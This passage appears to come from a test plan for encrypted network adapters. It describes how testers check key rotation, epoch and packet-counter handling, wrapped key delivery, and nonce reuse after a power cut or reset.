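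P and Q exchange data at full speed for at least four minutes before the manager changes the key. At 800 gigabits per second, a domain that changes its packet keys every 4.3 billion packets reaches the first automatic change after about three minutes. The manager's key change resets the packet counter, so making it earlier would hide a fault in the automatic change.

The manager then rotates the domain key twice, because the second rotation reuses the original key's slot. After each rotation, the capture should show the other association number, epoch 0 and a packet counter restarted from zero. The transfer should continue without a pause, and neither `sdi11InInvalidSa` nor `sdi11InAuthFailPkts` should rise.

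The driver interface labels each delivered key as raw or wrapped (encrypted under another key). Testers should confirm that the manager sends wrapped keys and that only the adapter's trusted part can unwrap them.

The consortium's general list of rekeying parameters includes the epoch and the nonce mask, but its proposed Linux message fields include neither. Vendors have to add them, possibly in different ways.

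### Test 6: a reboot

The testers cut the power to P while it is sending and block its connection to the domain manager before it restarts. Unless P has saved its packet counter, it should send no protected packets for domain 11. It should not send the job's data unencrypted either, so the outgoing bypass counter should stay at zero.

Once the testers restore the connection, P should get a new epoch or key and resume. The recorder compares the new packets with those from before the power cut. A new epoch should be higher than the old one, and its counter should start from zero. An adapter that saved its counter may keep the old epoch, but its first counter value must be higher than any it used before.

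If a packet repeats an earlier combination of SSI, epoch and counter under the same domain key, P has reused a nonce and fails the test. The testers should repeat the procedure once with a driver restart and once with a firmware reset, because an adapter may save its counter in one case and lose it in another. Finally, the manager deletes domain 40 and replaces domain 11's temporary key with a random one that the testers don't know.
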